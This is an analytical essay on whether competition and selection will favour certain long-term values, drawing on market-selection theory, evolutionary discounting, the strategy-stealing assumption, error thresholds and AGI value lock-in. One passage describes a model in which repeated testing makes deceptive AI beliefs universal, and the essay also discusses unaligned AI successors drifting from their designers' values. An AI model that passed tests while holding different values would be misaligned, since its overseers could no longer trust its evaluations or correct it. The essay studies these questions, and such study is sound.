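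A more patient trader may also save less in a growing economy, as Blume and Easley show. If the economy grows by 3% per period, a trader with a discount factor of 0.98 can overtake a more patient one with a discount factor of 0.99. This happens, for instance, if the patient trader has logarithmic utility and the other's utility is the square root of consumption. The patient trader expects to be much richer later and to get little from extra consumption then, so has more reason to consume now. The other trader's benefit from extra consumption falls more slowly as consumption rises, so that trader has more reason to save.

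In incomplete markets, a trader with correct beliefs can lose to one with wrong beliefs. Blume and Easley describe two equally patient traders who buy the same asset. One correctly expects it to double their money, while the other always expects it to triple their money. Because the optimist saves more, the well-informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 2% in ten periods. The optimist would lose if the two could bet directly on the asset's return, but no such bet is available. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived. They also report Beker and Chattopadhyay's finding that, in a market with only money and one risky asset, a patient trader with correct beliefs can still be driven out.

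Real markets do not offer a claim on every event. For example, nobody can buy insurance against most of what might happen by the year 3000. Real traders also die, and their heirs may be less patient, so a family can lose its advantage long before 453 years have passed. The theorems support Christiano's claim about investors only if something in the world behaves like a trader who lives forever and never changes. A well-designed endowment or a machine might do so, but the claim still depends on how faithfully successors keep the original investor's preferences.

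Selection in these models favours the most patient agents, but they care only about their own consumption, now and later, so they are not altruists.

### Why evolution made people discount the future

Research on how time preference evolved seems at first to contradict Christiano. In the simplest biological model, evolution favours people who discount the future at a rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. Robson and Samuelson explain this in terms of births. A woman who delays having a child may die first, and other people's families grow while she waits. Waiting therefore has to lead to more children to make up for both.

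Their model nevertheless assumes that evolution selects for the highest growth in the long run. The discount applies to the timing of births, not to the final result. If a population grows by 2% a year, one child born now will lead to as many descendants in a thousand years as 1.02 children born next year. An agent who cared only about the number of those distant descendants would therefore hurry to have children. If uploads doubled in number every day, one that cared only about the far future should be in an even greater hurry to copy itself.

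According to Collins, in *Natural selection and saving*, the discount rate in an earlier model by Hansson and Stuart tracks the population's long-term growth rate, somewhere between zero and a few per cent a year. Yet the model also requires that all generations count equally.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), found a discount that does reflect a weaker stake in later generations. Consider a mother who can give up something now so that her daughter will benefit one generation later, at the age the mother is today. A daughter carries half of her mother's genes. For the exchange to leave the mother's fitness unchanged, the daughter's benefit must be twice the mother's cost. If T is the length of a generation and p the rate of population growth, the interest rate i that makes her indifferent is

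i = (ln 2)/T + p

If a generation lasts 28.9 years (the figure for Taiwan in 1906) and the population isn't growing, this comes to 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term real interest rates. He also allowed for uncertainty about which relative would receive a benefit, and calculated that a woman of 20 should value a benefit due when she is 40 at about 53% of its nominal value. For delays of more than 50 years, people of every age should discount at roughly 2% a year.

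At Rogers's rate, a benefit to one descendant a thousand years from now counts for about one 26-billionth as much as the same benefit today. This does not by itself rule out evolution producing long views, because the halving applies to a benefit that goes to a single heir. In a population of constant size, the average person has two children who each carry half of that person's genes and four grandchildren who each carry a quarter, so a benefit that reached all of someone's descendants would not shrink in this way. A benefit to an exact copy would not shrink either, because the factor of a half comes from mixing genes with a partner. In Rogers's equations, if the same person makes the sacrifice and receives the benefit, the discount on utility falls to the rate of population growth. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, which compares several such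 models, similarly finds that transfers between generations bring the interest rate down to the rate of population growth when there is only one sex. The halving therefore quantifies one part of Christiano's second explanation, that humans can make only lossy copies.

*Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (Robson and Szentes, 2008) accepts Rogers's basic insight about where utility comes from but shows that his 2% prediction does not follow. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) gives one reason. Rogers's argument implies an interest rate of about 2.8% for a mother of 25 whose newborn will benefit at 25, but 2.3% for a mother of 30. The market rate cannot equal both, so at least one of these mothers would not be at the balance point that Rogers assumes.

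In Robson and colleagues' replacement model, sexual reproduction makes parents favour their own survival over their children's, much as Rogers would expect. But parents who are more likely to survive have more reason to wait for later rewards, so sex may well make people more patient overall. It is therefore no longer clear that sexual reproduction explains human impatience at all.

The simple model, in which people discount the future at the rate of mortality plus population growth, predicts less discounting than studies find, so something else must add to it. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that hunter-gatherers' annual mortality rose from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, and that the population barely grew on average over two million years. Studies of people today have put discount rates as high as 12 to 20% a year.

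Their amendment lets disasters strike everyone together. Suppose a population grows by 2% a year for a century, until it is seven times its original size, and then an epidemic kills six people in seven. Average growth is close to zero. But the epidemic kills the same share of every family, so a family that delays births still falls behind by 2% for each year of delay. Evolution then favours a discount rate higher than average growth plus average mortality. If shared disasters affect some ages more than others, the rate can also change with age.

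This narrows the gap but may not close it. Human populations have seldom grown by more than about 4% a year through births alone. If ordinary mortality adds at most another 4 percentage points, this simple version of the model gives a discount rate of at most 8%, well below the highest estimates. Evolution gave people rough preferences rather than a formula, so some of the remaining difference may come from laboratory and market choices that have little to do with reproduction.

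### Why long views have been slow to arrive

Hanson agrees with Christiano that concern for the distant future should eventually win, and he treats its absence so far as a puzzle about planning. *Long Views Are Coming* describes all of history as a fierce competition to control the distant future, yet nearly all the behaviour this competition has produced involves looking only a short way ahead. Predators and prey evolved to plan parts of a chase. After much cultural selection, farmers learned to plan for a year, keeping grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today can manage modest plans for a few years but fail badly at longer ones.

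Long-term plans are hard to make well, and planners have little reason to try. Hanson says that a failed five-year plan can wreck a career, while someone who makes a bad fifty-year plan may have a long, comfortable career before anyone finds out. He suggests rewarding accuracy through prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. He also suggests letting organisations reinvest all their assets, so that selection would favour those whose assets grow best. He thinks longer lives might not help much, because even immortals can put the short run first.

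Each nation, firm, religion or family has its own reasons to learn to plan further ahead, so no central authority would need to arrange this. Hanson calls the process a "race to the top" and considers the day when the dominant actors take a long view one of the most important dates in the future.

His account of the obstacles suggests that selection does not favour caring about the future by itself. Someone who cares deeply about the year 3000, but can predict how present choices will affect it no better than chance, gives up things today and gets nothing in return. Similarly, in the survival index, bad beliefs can wipe out the advantage of a high discount factor. Concern combined with competence should spread, but until long-range competence exists, caring mainly about the near future may be fitter.

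In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson adds that a long view leaves an agent less free to pursue what it likes. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours can mostly make art and fall in love, but someone who cares about the next decade has to work, eat and keep friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last the year but may not last for decades. Hanson complains that people who say they take a long view mostly debate what they want, and assume that someone will bring competition under control.

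If he is right, his prediction and Christiano's are harder to tell apart than they seem. An agent that wants descendants and one that wants a happy universe in the year 3000 will both spend the centuries before then saving, expanding and defending what they have. If we saw successful agents doing this, we could not tell which of the two values selection had favoured.

### From patience to altruism

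Christiano is hopeful because he expects that once selection has removed preferences about the near term, those that remain will be mostly altruistic. *Why might the future be good?* gives several reasons, based on his own observations, which he warns are mainly of academics and intellectuals. People thinking about the far future seem to reach socially admirable judgments, even if nobody will hold them to account. They mostly respect the views they would hold after reflection, and dislike attempts to lock in hasty ones. Even those who care most about their own family, nation or species rarely want a large part of civilisation's resources for themselves, and their concern tends to widen as their basic needs are met.

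He therefore expects a compromise among humanity's long-term values to be perhaps 10 times worse than his own ideal, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He also thinks altruists would produce most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because nobody else would be trying to create as much.

People can express concern for the distant future while sacrificing almost nothing for it. Selection favours people who actually make sacrifices, and they may differ from those who only express concern. The patient egoists in market models would make these sacrifices as readily as any altruist. Christiano expects selfish preferences to die off, at least if the self is defined narrowly and ends with one lifetime. But an upload, or a ruler with very long life extension, could be selfish and still care about the year 3000.

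Crawford supports the objection with the example of fanatics, who care a great deal about the future but want it to be something that Christiano would find terrible. In one of his models, 1% of the population are altruists concerned with the long run, 0.2% are fanatics, and the rest think only of the short term. The altruists spread their values at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and everybody else at 1. The altruists grow to just over 20% of the population, then decline as the fanatics take over. Selection in this model favours patience, since the short-term majority disappears, but it favours the fanatics' values over the altruists'.

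The model shows what would happen if fanatics spread faster, but it is unclear whether they do. *Should we expect the future to be good* considers two reasons why they might not. The first is that impartial concern for others appeals to more people than fanaticism does. Crawford accepts this for peaceful and prosperous times, but notes that fanatical movements have grown quickly in times of fear, when people want a clear doctrine and a group to belong to. The second is that altruists may be closer to the leading edge of technology. That lead could be temporary, and fanatics would be quicker to use new technology ruthlessly. Fanatics might also seize power without many followers. But altruists may reason better and compromise more easily, which would give them influence out of proportion to their numbers.

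An appendix to Crawford's paper contains a case that favours Christiano. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% of the population each, and the altruists with only 5%. In each period a different fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2, while the other nine shrink at a rate of 0.8. The altruists spread at a steady 1.5 and come to outnumber the fanatics, because each fanatical group's rate averages only 0.92 over a full cycle. Crusades and revolutions have tended not to last, which makes this case at least as realistic as the one with a permanently faster fanatical group. But the altruists would lose their advantage if a fanatical movement learned to hold on to its gains between crises.

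## Whether agents with different values can compete equally well by acting alike

The argument from selection needs agents with different values to spread at different rates, as Crawford's altruists and fanatics do. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, premise 4 fails, because far-sighted agents all gather resources first and pursue their separate goals later, so they spread at the same rate.

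### Where the assumption comes from

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

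In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied the idea to competition between humans and "unaligned" AI systems, whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Money and political power are flexible because their owner can decide later what to use them for.

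Christiano describes several ways the assumption can fail. Wei Dai suggested in the comments that it was a goal people should try to make true. Christiano replied that he had meant to assume it for the sake of an argument. Dai also warned against confusing it with the stronger claim that winning this influence would lead to a good future. Only the claim about influence is relevant to premise 4.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had already worked out some of the mathematics in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games the players' shares always add up to one, so one player can gain only if another loses. Taylor also assumes the rules treat all players alike. Suppose nine players compete and three of them form a bloc. The other six can split into two groups of three, each independently following the bloc's strategy without needing to know why it works. All three groups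 then expect the same share, so the six players expect two-thirds of the total, in proportion to their numbers.

The guarantee is weaker when the number of players facing a bloc is not a multiple of the bloc's size. For example, six players facing a bloc of four can form only one full copy of it, so the theorem guarantees them half rather than 60%.

Agents in a minority have no guarantee of competing equally well. Taylor describes a game in which only the players who choose the most popular action share the prize. If six out of ten players secretly agree on a number between one and a million, the other four will almost certainly guess wrong. Agents who share a value and start with 1% of the world's resources are in the same position wherever success depends on numbers, as it does in a legislature. This disadvantage comes from being few, so it would affect any values that started out rare.

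Copying is also harder in practice than in the theorem, as Taylor's post acknowledges, because the best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is. A desert country can't succeed by planting the same rice as its neighbour, so it has to copy the neighbour's skill at choosing crops that suit the land, which is harder to observe than the crops themselves.

### What the assumption requires

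An agent can copy a rival's strategy and still do badly by its own standards. To lose nothing by copying, it must be able to put off pursuing its goal. Someone who wants to relieve this year's famine, for example, cannot invest the relief fund for a century. The resources the agent gathers must also be as useful for its own goal as for its rivals' goals, and it must still hold its original values when it spends those resources.

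The strategy must do no harm that the agent cares about, and the total at stake must be fixed, as in Taylor's games. The agent must also eventually be able to spend what it has without losing it to a rival that is still investing. Otherwise, a far-sighted agent keeps gathering resources forever and its goal makes no difference to the world.

Christiano suggested simplifying the problem by considering only people's preferences about the long term. He argued that if humans care less about the distant future than AI systems do, the AI systems get a one-time advantage, but the competition afterwards works as before. Dai thought this too glib, since even a one-time advantage could mean that humanity loses much of what the universe has to offer. Christiano shared some of this worry, and was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI, wrongly thinking it a good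 idea.

Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, even with AI assistants of their own, because an assistant that respects its user's mistaken short-term wishes will do worse than a rival that doesn't have to. Christiano answered that he had in mind something like asking the assistant to make money and keep the user in control of it, rather than an instruction such as "Start a car company". The assistant would then do the difficult planning, but the user would still have to choose an assistant that will hand the money over.

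### An example with two trusts

Suppose two charitable trusts start with $1 million each, one to build hospitals and the other to build pyramids. Both earn 5% a year and reinvest everything for 200 years, growing to about $17.3 billion each. Each then spends all its money on its own purpose. Competition cannot favour either trust during those 200 years because their accounts are identical throughout.

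Now suppose the hospital trust also wants to help patients in the meantime, so it spends 1% of its assets on them at the end of each year. After t years, it has 0.99ᵗ times as much wealth as the pyramid trust.

| Years | Hospital trust's wealth relative to pyramid trust's | Hospital trust's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.65% |
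| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.004% |

The hospital trust still grows to about $2.3 billion after 200 years, but spending about $0.6 billion along the way has reduced its final wealth by $15 billion. That is a bad trade if treatment always costs the same and patients matter equally whenever they live. If the trust cares more about today's patients, it may be right to accept the loss, but its share still shrinks.

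The hospital trust's share of the combined wealth keeps shrinking only if the spending is repeated. If the trust gave away 20% of its assets once, at the start, and then reinvested everything, it would keep about 44% of the combined wealth indefinitely. Even repeated spending takes a long time to matter if the amounts are very small. A trust that spent a millionth of its assets each year would need almost 700,000 years to fall to half its rival's wealth.

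Research on market selection is consistent with this. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) calculates a survival index for traders who can differ in their beliefs, how they learn, their attitude to risk, their impatience and how much they care about keeping up with other people's consumption. These traits affect how much traders save or how they invest. They do not include what a trader finally buys, such as a hospital or a pyramid.

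### When copying fails

In the 2025 talk *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith argues that the assumption that agents with different values can compete equally well by acting alike may well be false in important ways. He distinguishes the labour used to compete, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what they value. Parents who are useless in a fight can still hire an excellent guard. In the same way, humans might direct AI systems that compete far better than any human could. Carlsmith asks whether some values would remain a handicap even then.

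Moral constraints are one possible reason why agents with different values can't always act alike. If two companies want a mining licence from a corrupt minister and only one will pay a bribe, the other loses the licence, whatever it planned to do with the profits. Agents with bad values can face the same handicap. For example, a sect bent on conquest may forbid its members to break an oath. But people with good aims probably accept more such limits than people with bad ones, so moral constraints tend to put good values at a disadvantage, except where a reputation for honesty is worth more than what a bribe would gain.

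Even an agent without absolute rules may object to what the winning strategy does. Suppose plantations that use slaves can undersell those that pay their workers. A planter who wants to reduce suffering could buy slaves, get rich and spend the fortune on abolition, but that makes sense only if the fortune eventually prevents much more suffering than it caused. A competitor who just wants a bigger house doesn't have to weigh that suffering against his gains. Carlsmith thinks the success of liberal democracies offers little reassurance, because a hundred years of history is weak evidence about all the political systems that might be possible, some of which could be both crueller and more competitive.

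When the winning strategy is harmful, competition favours agents that are indifferent to the harm rather than malicious ones. Anyone whose values conflict with the winning strategy has the same problem as the abolitionist, including a wilderness lover who can win only by paving over forests and a bigot who can win only by employing the people he hates. But most conceivable goals have nothing to do with suffering, so agents that care about it will often face rivals that don't.

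Other values require protecting something fragile, such as biological humans in Carlsmith's example. If industry overheats the planet or an enemy releases a deadly virus, a group made up entirely of software can carry on, while a group that cares about humans has to divert resources to shelters. A dictator who insists on living forever in the same body is vulnerable too, since one assassin could end the project. This vulnerability therefore puts humane values at a disadvantage against goals like making paperclips, which can be postponed until the danger has passed, but not against every bad value.

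It can also be easier to persuade people of some values than others. A movement that promises its members land can explain its goal much more quickly than one that wants to balance the interests of people not yet born. Whether this favours bad values depends on the audience, as Crawford's contrast between peaceful and fearful times suggests.

Owners can also direct others more effectively toward goals that are easy to check. An owner can easily check whether employees or an AI system increased the number of clicks on a website, but not whether they made its readers wiser. Carlsmith treats the difficulty of directing AI at goals like wisdom as a separate problem, which technical work might solve. However, an owner who refuses to pay bribes would still be at a disadvantage even with perfectly obedient machines.

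The last case on this part of Carlsmith's list is a rival that doesn't stop to think. Suppose two settlers arrive in a valley, and one of them asks who depends on the river before building a dam. By the time the answer comes, the other has built one and controls the water. The hasty settler might be horrified to learn of the villages downstream, so the two differ in caution more than in values. A cautious settler with bad values would lose to a hasty one in the same way. But the delay hurts good values more if people need time to work out what is good, as Crawford's hesitant altruists do.

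An audience member asked whether these failures count against good values in particular. Carlsmith admitted that his approach is a little "cheat-sy", because he can look for a weakness in good values and then choose a rival that lacks it. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over one's own. His examples therefore show that values are likely to differ in fitness, but not that the fitter values are bad or that anyone will hold them.

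Threats can cause a further failure because they make the total at stake uncertain. Suppose two equally armed powers want to control a territory, and each values its own victory at 10. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning, and there is a 40% chance that they destroy the territory, an outcome both value at 0. One power cares about the people who live there and values its rival's victory at 6, because those people would survive. The other values its rival's victory at 0.

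Fighting is worth 4.8 to the caring power (0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6), so it would rather surrender and get 6. Fighting is worth 3 to the callous power, which would get 0 by surrendering. The callous power can therefore credibly threaten war, while the caring power would be bluffing if it did the same. Of all these failures, this one most clearly puts altruists at a disadvantage, because an altruist has something to lose even when somebody else wins.

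A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raises the extreme case of "vacuum decay", a collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If triggering it is physically possible, an agent with very few resources could threaten all the others unless somebody policed the whole of space.

### Races that everyone loses, and values that always lose

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems that competition creates, and that Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" does not separate them clearly enough. An arms race is an example of the first. Each country builds weapons because the other does, though both would prefer smaller arsenals. If both cut their weapons spending from 10% of income to 2%, the balance of power stays the same and each has an extra 8% of its income for other things. Because both would be better off, an agreement can end the race if each side can be confident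 that the other will comply. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such races, partly because better technology may make promises more credible.

Suppose one of the countries values weapons for their own sake. A treaty that reduced its arsenal would take away what it wants, so there is no arms control deal that both countries would prefer to the race. The other country must either keep up or fall behind. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with expansion-only values, which wants to consume resources as fast as possible and would have no reason to agree to slow down. Setting a good example doesn't help either. The only options left are to stop such agents from arising or to limit their growth, which takes far more control than a treaty between willing parties.

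Most of the other failures fall somewhere between these two cases. The planter who wants a bigger house doesn't value slavery for its own sake, and might accept a general ban in return for some land. An agreement could then spare the abolitionist the choice between cruelty and bankruptcy. The abolitionist would still have to compensate the other planter for giving up a real advantage. But bargaining can replace a handicap that compounds every year with a one-time loss, which the example of the two trusts suggests is a large improvement.

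### Wanting the right things or planning well

An agent may do what helps it compete because it enjoys doing it, or because it understands that doing it will serve some other goal later. A squirrel that likes burying nuts has food in winter without having planned for it. A person who hates storing food can also survive the winter if they realise they will need the food and store it anyway. To this extent, strategic skill and values suited to competition are substitutes, and selection removes agents that have too little of both.

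A commenter on the talk suggests that people disagree about strategy-stealing partly because they use "values" to mean two different things: the strategies by which an animal or a traditional culture survives, and goals that need not have anything to do with survival. A squirrel cannot decide to live like a beaver, but agents with goals of the second kind can change their behaviour when a rival finds something that works better, so the strategy-stealing assumption is much more plausible for them.

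If agents become better planners over time, selection should act mostly on their values at first and mostly on their rationality later. Short-sighted agents act on whatever they want now, so those whose wants don't help them compete fall behind. Once all agents can plan far ahead and are patient enough to wait for what they want, those wants no longer put them at a disadvantage, and the main differences left are in how well they plan.

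The timing of that change matters a great deal. Suppose gardeners begin with half of all resources and spend 1% of theirs on gardens each generation, while everyone else reinvests everything. Learning to put off gardening stops their share from falling but does not restore what they have lost. If they learn this after 50 generations, they still have 38% of all resources and can keep that share. If they take 500 generations, they have only 0.65% left.

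The same reasoning applies to AI systems that design their own successors. Any slight concern that early systems have for human welfare is more likely to last if patient, capable planners appear within a few generations. A system that devoted only a millionth of its resources to humans would lose very little in that time. But if competition made the Earth so hostile that keeping humans alive took far more resources, a millionth might not be enough.

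Planning may not be a perfect substitute for fit values, however. It takes time and effort, whereas an agent that enjoys accumulating resources does not have to keep a further goal in mind. Carlsmith suggests that agents may gain an advantage as they come to value useful things for their own sake, which would gradually push them towards expansion-only values. For example, someone who saves for thirty years in order to travel may come to value saving itself and lose the wish to travel. If such people save even slightly more than those who still want to travel, selection can keep changing values among agents that plan equally well.

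## How well values survive copying and the design of successors

Successor fidelity is how closely the values of an agent's copies, heirs or later self match its own. The saver who ends up wanting savings more than travel, for example, has failed to pass a value on to a later self. If fidelity is poor, premise 3 fails, because selection cannot make a value more common when its holders keep producing successors that want something else. If fidelity is perfect and takes no resources to maintain, premise 4 becomes doubtful instead, because strategy-stealing is much easier and the starting mix of values can persist.

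### How many errors a value can survive

Suppose the holders of a value leave 1 + s successors for every one that other agents leave, but a fraction u of those successors fail to inherit the value. The value persists only if

(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1

With an advantage of 1%, the error rate has to stay below about 1%. Even then the value does not take over completely, because errors keep producing ordinary agents. Its share of the population settles at

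p = [(1 + s)(1 − u) − 1] / s

If s is 1% and u is 0.2%, this comes to about 80%. At an error rate of 0.5% it is about half, and above about 1% the value disappears, even though its holders still leave more successors than anyone else.

This is a special case of a model that Bull, Meyers and Lachmann use in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (2005) to explain the "error threshold", the error rate above which a population loses its fittest type. They stress that the type's share falls gradually to zero as errors become more common. If some errors recreate the fittest type, it never vanishes entirely. Values probably behave like this, since converts and people who reinvent an old idea would keep a badly copied value alive at a low level.

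The strict faith whose members have three children to their neighbours' two, and lose one child in six, would reach this kind of balance at 50% of the population, whatever its starting share. It would disappear if it lost more than a third of its children. The Hutterites, with nine children to their neighbours' two, could lose three-quarters of theirs and still grow as a share of the population. An advantage of one part in a million, by contrast, helps only if fewer than one successor in a million fails to inherit the value. A long technological stagnation would therefore give tiny advantages time to spread, but only if copying were almost perfect.

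The chemist Manfred Eigen discovered the threshold in 1971 while studying how the first self-replicating molecules could have evolved. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, describes it as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate, since a longer genome has more places for errors. A similar limit should apply to complicated values. Suppose each part of a value is miscopied once in 10,000 copies, and any mistake destroys the value's 1% advantage. The value can then have at most about 99 parts. It is harsh to assume that any mistake destroys the advantage, because someone who forgets one clause of a constitution may still uphold the rest. But the example suggests that careless copying favours simple values, such as a wish for more territory, over values that need long explanations.

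Poor copying can also make the fitter type lose. Suppose a strict creed gives its members a 5% advantage in births but loses 6% of their children, while a relaxed creed gives a 2% advantage and loses 1%. The strict creed shrinks relative to the rest of the population (1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987) and the relaxed one grows (1.02 × 0.99 = 1.010). Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest", in which a type wins at high error rates because its faulty copies are still nearly as fit as the original. Wilke cites experiments with self-copying computer programs that showed this even in populations of 250, though he knew of no conclusive case in real viruses.

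Wilke also argued that the threshold disappears if some errors are fatal, but *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* disputes this. The dispute matters less for values, because a child who leaves a faith normally goes on living and competing. The theory's assumption of fixed fitnesses is a more relevant limit, because it means the conclusions do not carry over to frequency-dependent selection.

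### Why competition might favour carelessness

Competition could stop affecting which values dominate if one AI system with fixed goals took over, or if many systems designed successors that shared their values perfectly. If copying remained imperfect, values would keep changing and competition would keep selecting among them.

The strategy-stealing assumption is the main reason to expect decoupling, but it holds only if agents can keep their values intact without putting themselves at a disadvantage. An agent that wants to build hospitals has to check that each new version of itself still wants hospitals before putting it to work, while an agent that is happy for any successor to hold power can skip the check. Similarly, an empire that fears its colonies will break away may found fewer of them, and a believer who fears doubt may avoid useful books. Agents that worry less about such changes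 can expand and learn more freely.

Advocates of this view use the term "autopoietic agents" for beings whose actions increase, in expectation, the number and influence of beings similar to themselves. The word means "self-producing" and describes behaviour, whatever the motive. A machine that wanted only paperclips would qualify if it spread machines like itself. Almost by definition, the most effectively autopoietic agents will control the future, so the substantive question is how similar their successors will be to them. An agent can expand faster if it skips checks on its successors, but those successors may then be less like it. The best balance between speed and fidelity depends on the circumstances and may involve copying that is far from perfect.

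For example, suppose an agent replaces itself with new copies every year, and 2% of the copies drift to other values if nobody checks them. A check that uses 0.5% of the agent's resources cuts this to 0.1%. After one year, successors with the original values would hold 99.4% of the resources they would have held if copying were perfect without any checks, compared with 98% if the agent checked nothing. A second check that uses another 0.5% and cuts drift to 0.01% would lower the figure to 99%, so even an agent devoted to its present values should stop after the first. It would still fall behind a rival that doesn't care what its successors value, and after about 115 years its size relative to that rival would be half what it was at the start.

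Genetic copying involves a similar trade-off. In 1937, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, given that most mutations are harmful. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, describe two pressures against lowering the rate: some mutations are useful, and proofreading takes time and energy. Liu and Zhang let yeast accumulate random mutations with very little selection. If selection had already made yeast's DNA copying about as accurate as it could, these mutations should nearly always have made copying less accurate. But 13 of 44 lines copied their DNA significantly more accurately than their ancestor, and ten of those had at least halved their error rate. Liu and Zhang conclude that selection keeps yeast's error rate well above the lowest it could reach.

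*A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence* (Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues, 2018) reports that a poliovirus mutant that made fewer copying errors had only 78% of the ordinary virus's fitness, because its slower reproduction outweighed the reduced harm from errors. When the researchers selected for speed by collecting the offspring after only four and a half hours, the mutant reverted to the less accurate form within 15 rounds in all five populations.

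*Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* describes a rival explanation for why genetic copying stays imperfect. Selection generally lowers error rates until it reaches a limit, and one such limit is chance. Errors persist because further accuracy would bring too small a benefit for selection to act on, whether or not it would take many resources. This is only limited reassurance about successor fidelity, because a mutation usually harms the organism that carries it, while a successor with changed values may compete just as well as before. Only those who held the old values would then have reason to object, so selection may do less to preserve values than it does to preserve genes.

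### Would machines keep their values anyway?

An AI system's values might stay stable if it stored its goal in a separate module, because it could then improve the rest of its mind without changing the goal. But today's systems are not divided so neatly, and preserving a component labelled "goal" would not guarantee the same behaviour. For example, an upgrade that changed whom a program counts as a citizen would change the meaning of its orders to protect all citizens, even if the orders stayed the same.

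Another argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. If so, for any given values, some possible mind with those values could survive any level of competition. But these minds may not be equally likely to arise, and some values may make successors harder to design.

"Coherence theorems" show, roughly, that an agent can waste resources if it does not maximise some expected utility. Competition should therefore favour maximisers, which have reason to protect their goals from change. However, the theorems restrict how an agent's preferences fit together and put little restriction on what it prefers. It therefore seems that an agent that wants a wide range of successors to flourish can also maximise a utility function, and has an easier one to satisfy.

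The argument from better copying is harder to answer. Human values change partly because people die and cannot read one another's minds, and machines need not have either limitation. Those who expect competition to continue point out that the most powerful societies today are not those that try hardest to preserve their values, and that machines could alter their own design far more radically than people can. But the comparison with societies is weak, because a program can inspect its own copies without silencing anyone. A country that censors its people drives some of them abroad and keeps bad news from its rulers, which would weaken it even if censorship preserved its values perfectly.

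### How values could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the fullest case that values could become stable. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that would probably pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't firmly predict that anyone will build such institutions.

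Under their definition of global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before some moment, but afterwards all of them hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The actors may still be able to change their minds, as long as they almost certainly won't. The definition also covers a world in which selection has eliminated the alternatives, so lock-in could result from competition as well as end it.

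Storing the values is the easy part. Digital error correction keeps several copies of each piece of data and restores any that disagree with the majority. One reported failure rate for ordinary computer memory gives each bit a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day. At that rate, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without flipping. But with five copies of every bit, corrected daily, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) has a 99.99% chance of surviving that long without an error. Keeping the whole archive at five separate sites protects it against local disasters and brings the total to 25 times the original storage. All of this assumes that somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out machines.

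Error correction preserves data, but it cannot prevent a mind from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues accept that new experiences might occasionally shift AI systems' values if the systems store them as a mix of habits and intuitions, as humans seem to. Their main remedy is to store the original mind. An institution could then start a fresh copy of its founding AI, explain an unforeseen situation and ask for a judgment. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

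The original must learn something about the present before it can judge, and what it learns might change it too. The institution could therefore start many copies, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. Copies that know less could supervise those that know more. A majority vote would remove random errors. The institution could also frequently reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. If some topic kept unsettling the copies, a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid it, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

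These checks are only as good as the tests they use. Finnveden and colleagues note that a less informed supervisor may reject a good decision, because it can easily sound terrible in a summary that leaves out something crucial. A system might also pass its tests and still have the wrong values. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher 2026) models populations of AI models in which each belief has a test score and a separate score for its actual effects. Repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in these populations. An institution that tested every generation in the same way could become very good at preserving the ability to pass the tests, whether or not the intended values survived.

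Resetting a system to protect an institution's values could also weaken the institution's ability to compete. Formation Research, which agrees that digital minds could preserve values extremely well, suggests forced restarts as a way to end a lock-in. A restarted system would return to its earlier goals, but its knowledge of the world would be out of date, and rivals might use this to break its control.

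MacAskill adds that people, as well as institutions, could preserve their values. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. Without the copies, a longer life may do little to preserve a dictator's influence. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

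Designing successors may matter more than living forever. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler would not need to watch citizens who were designed never to rebel. Even without a ruler, each generation could design the next to keep its moral views, and people might alter their own minds so that they could never give up a religious or political belief.

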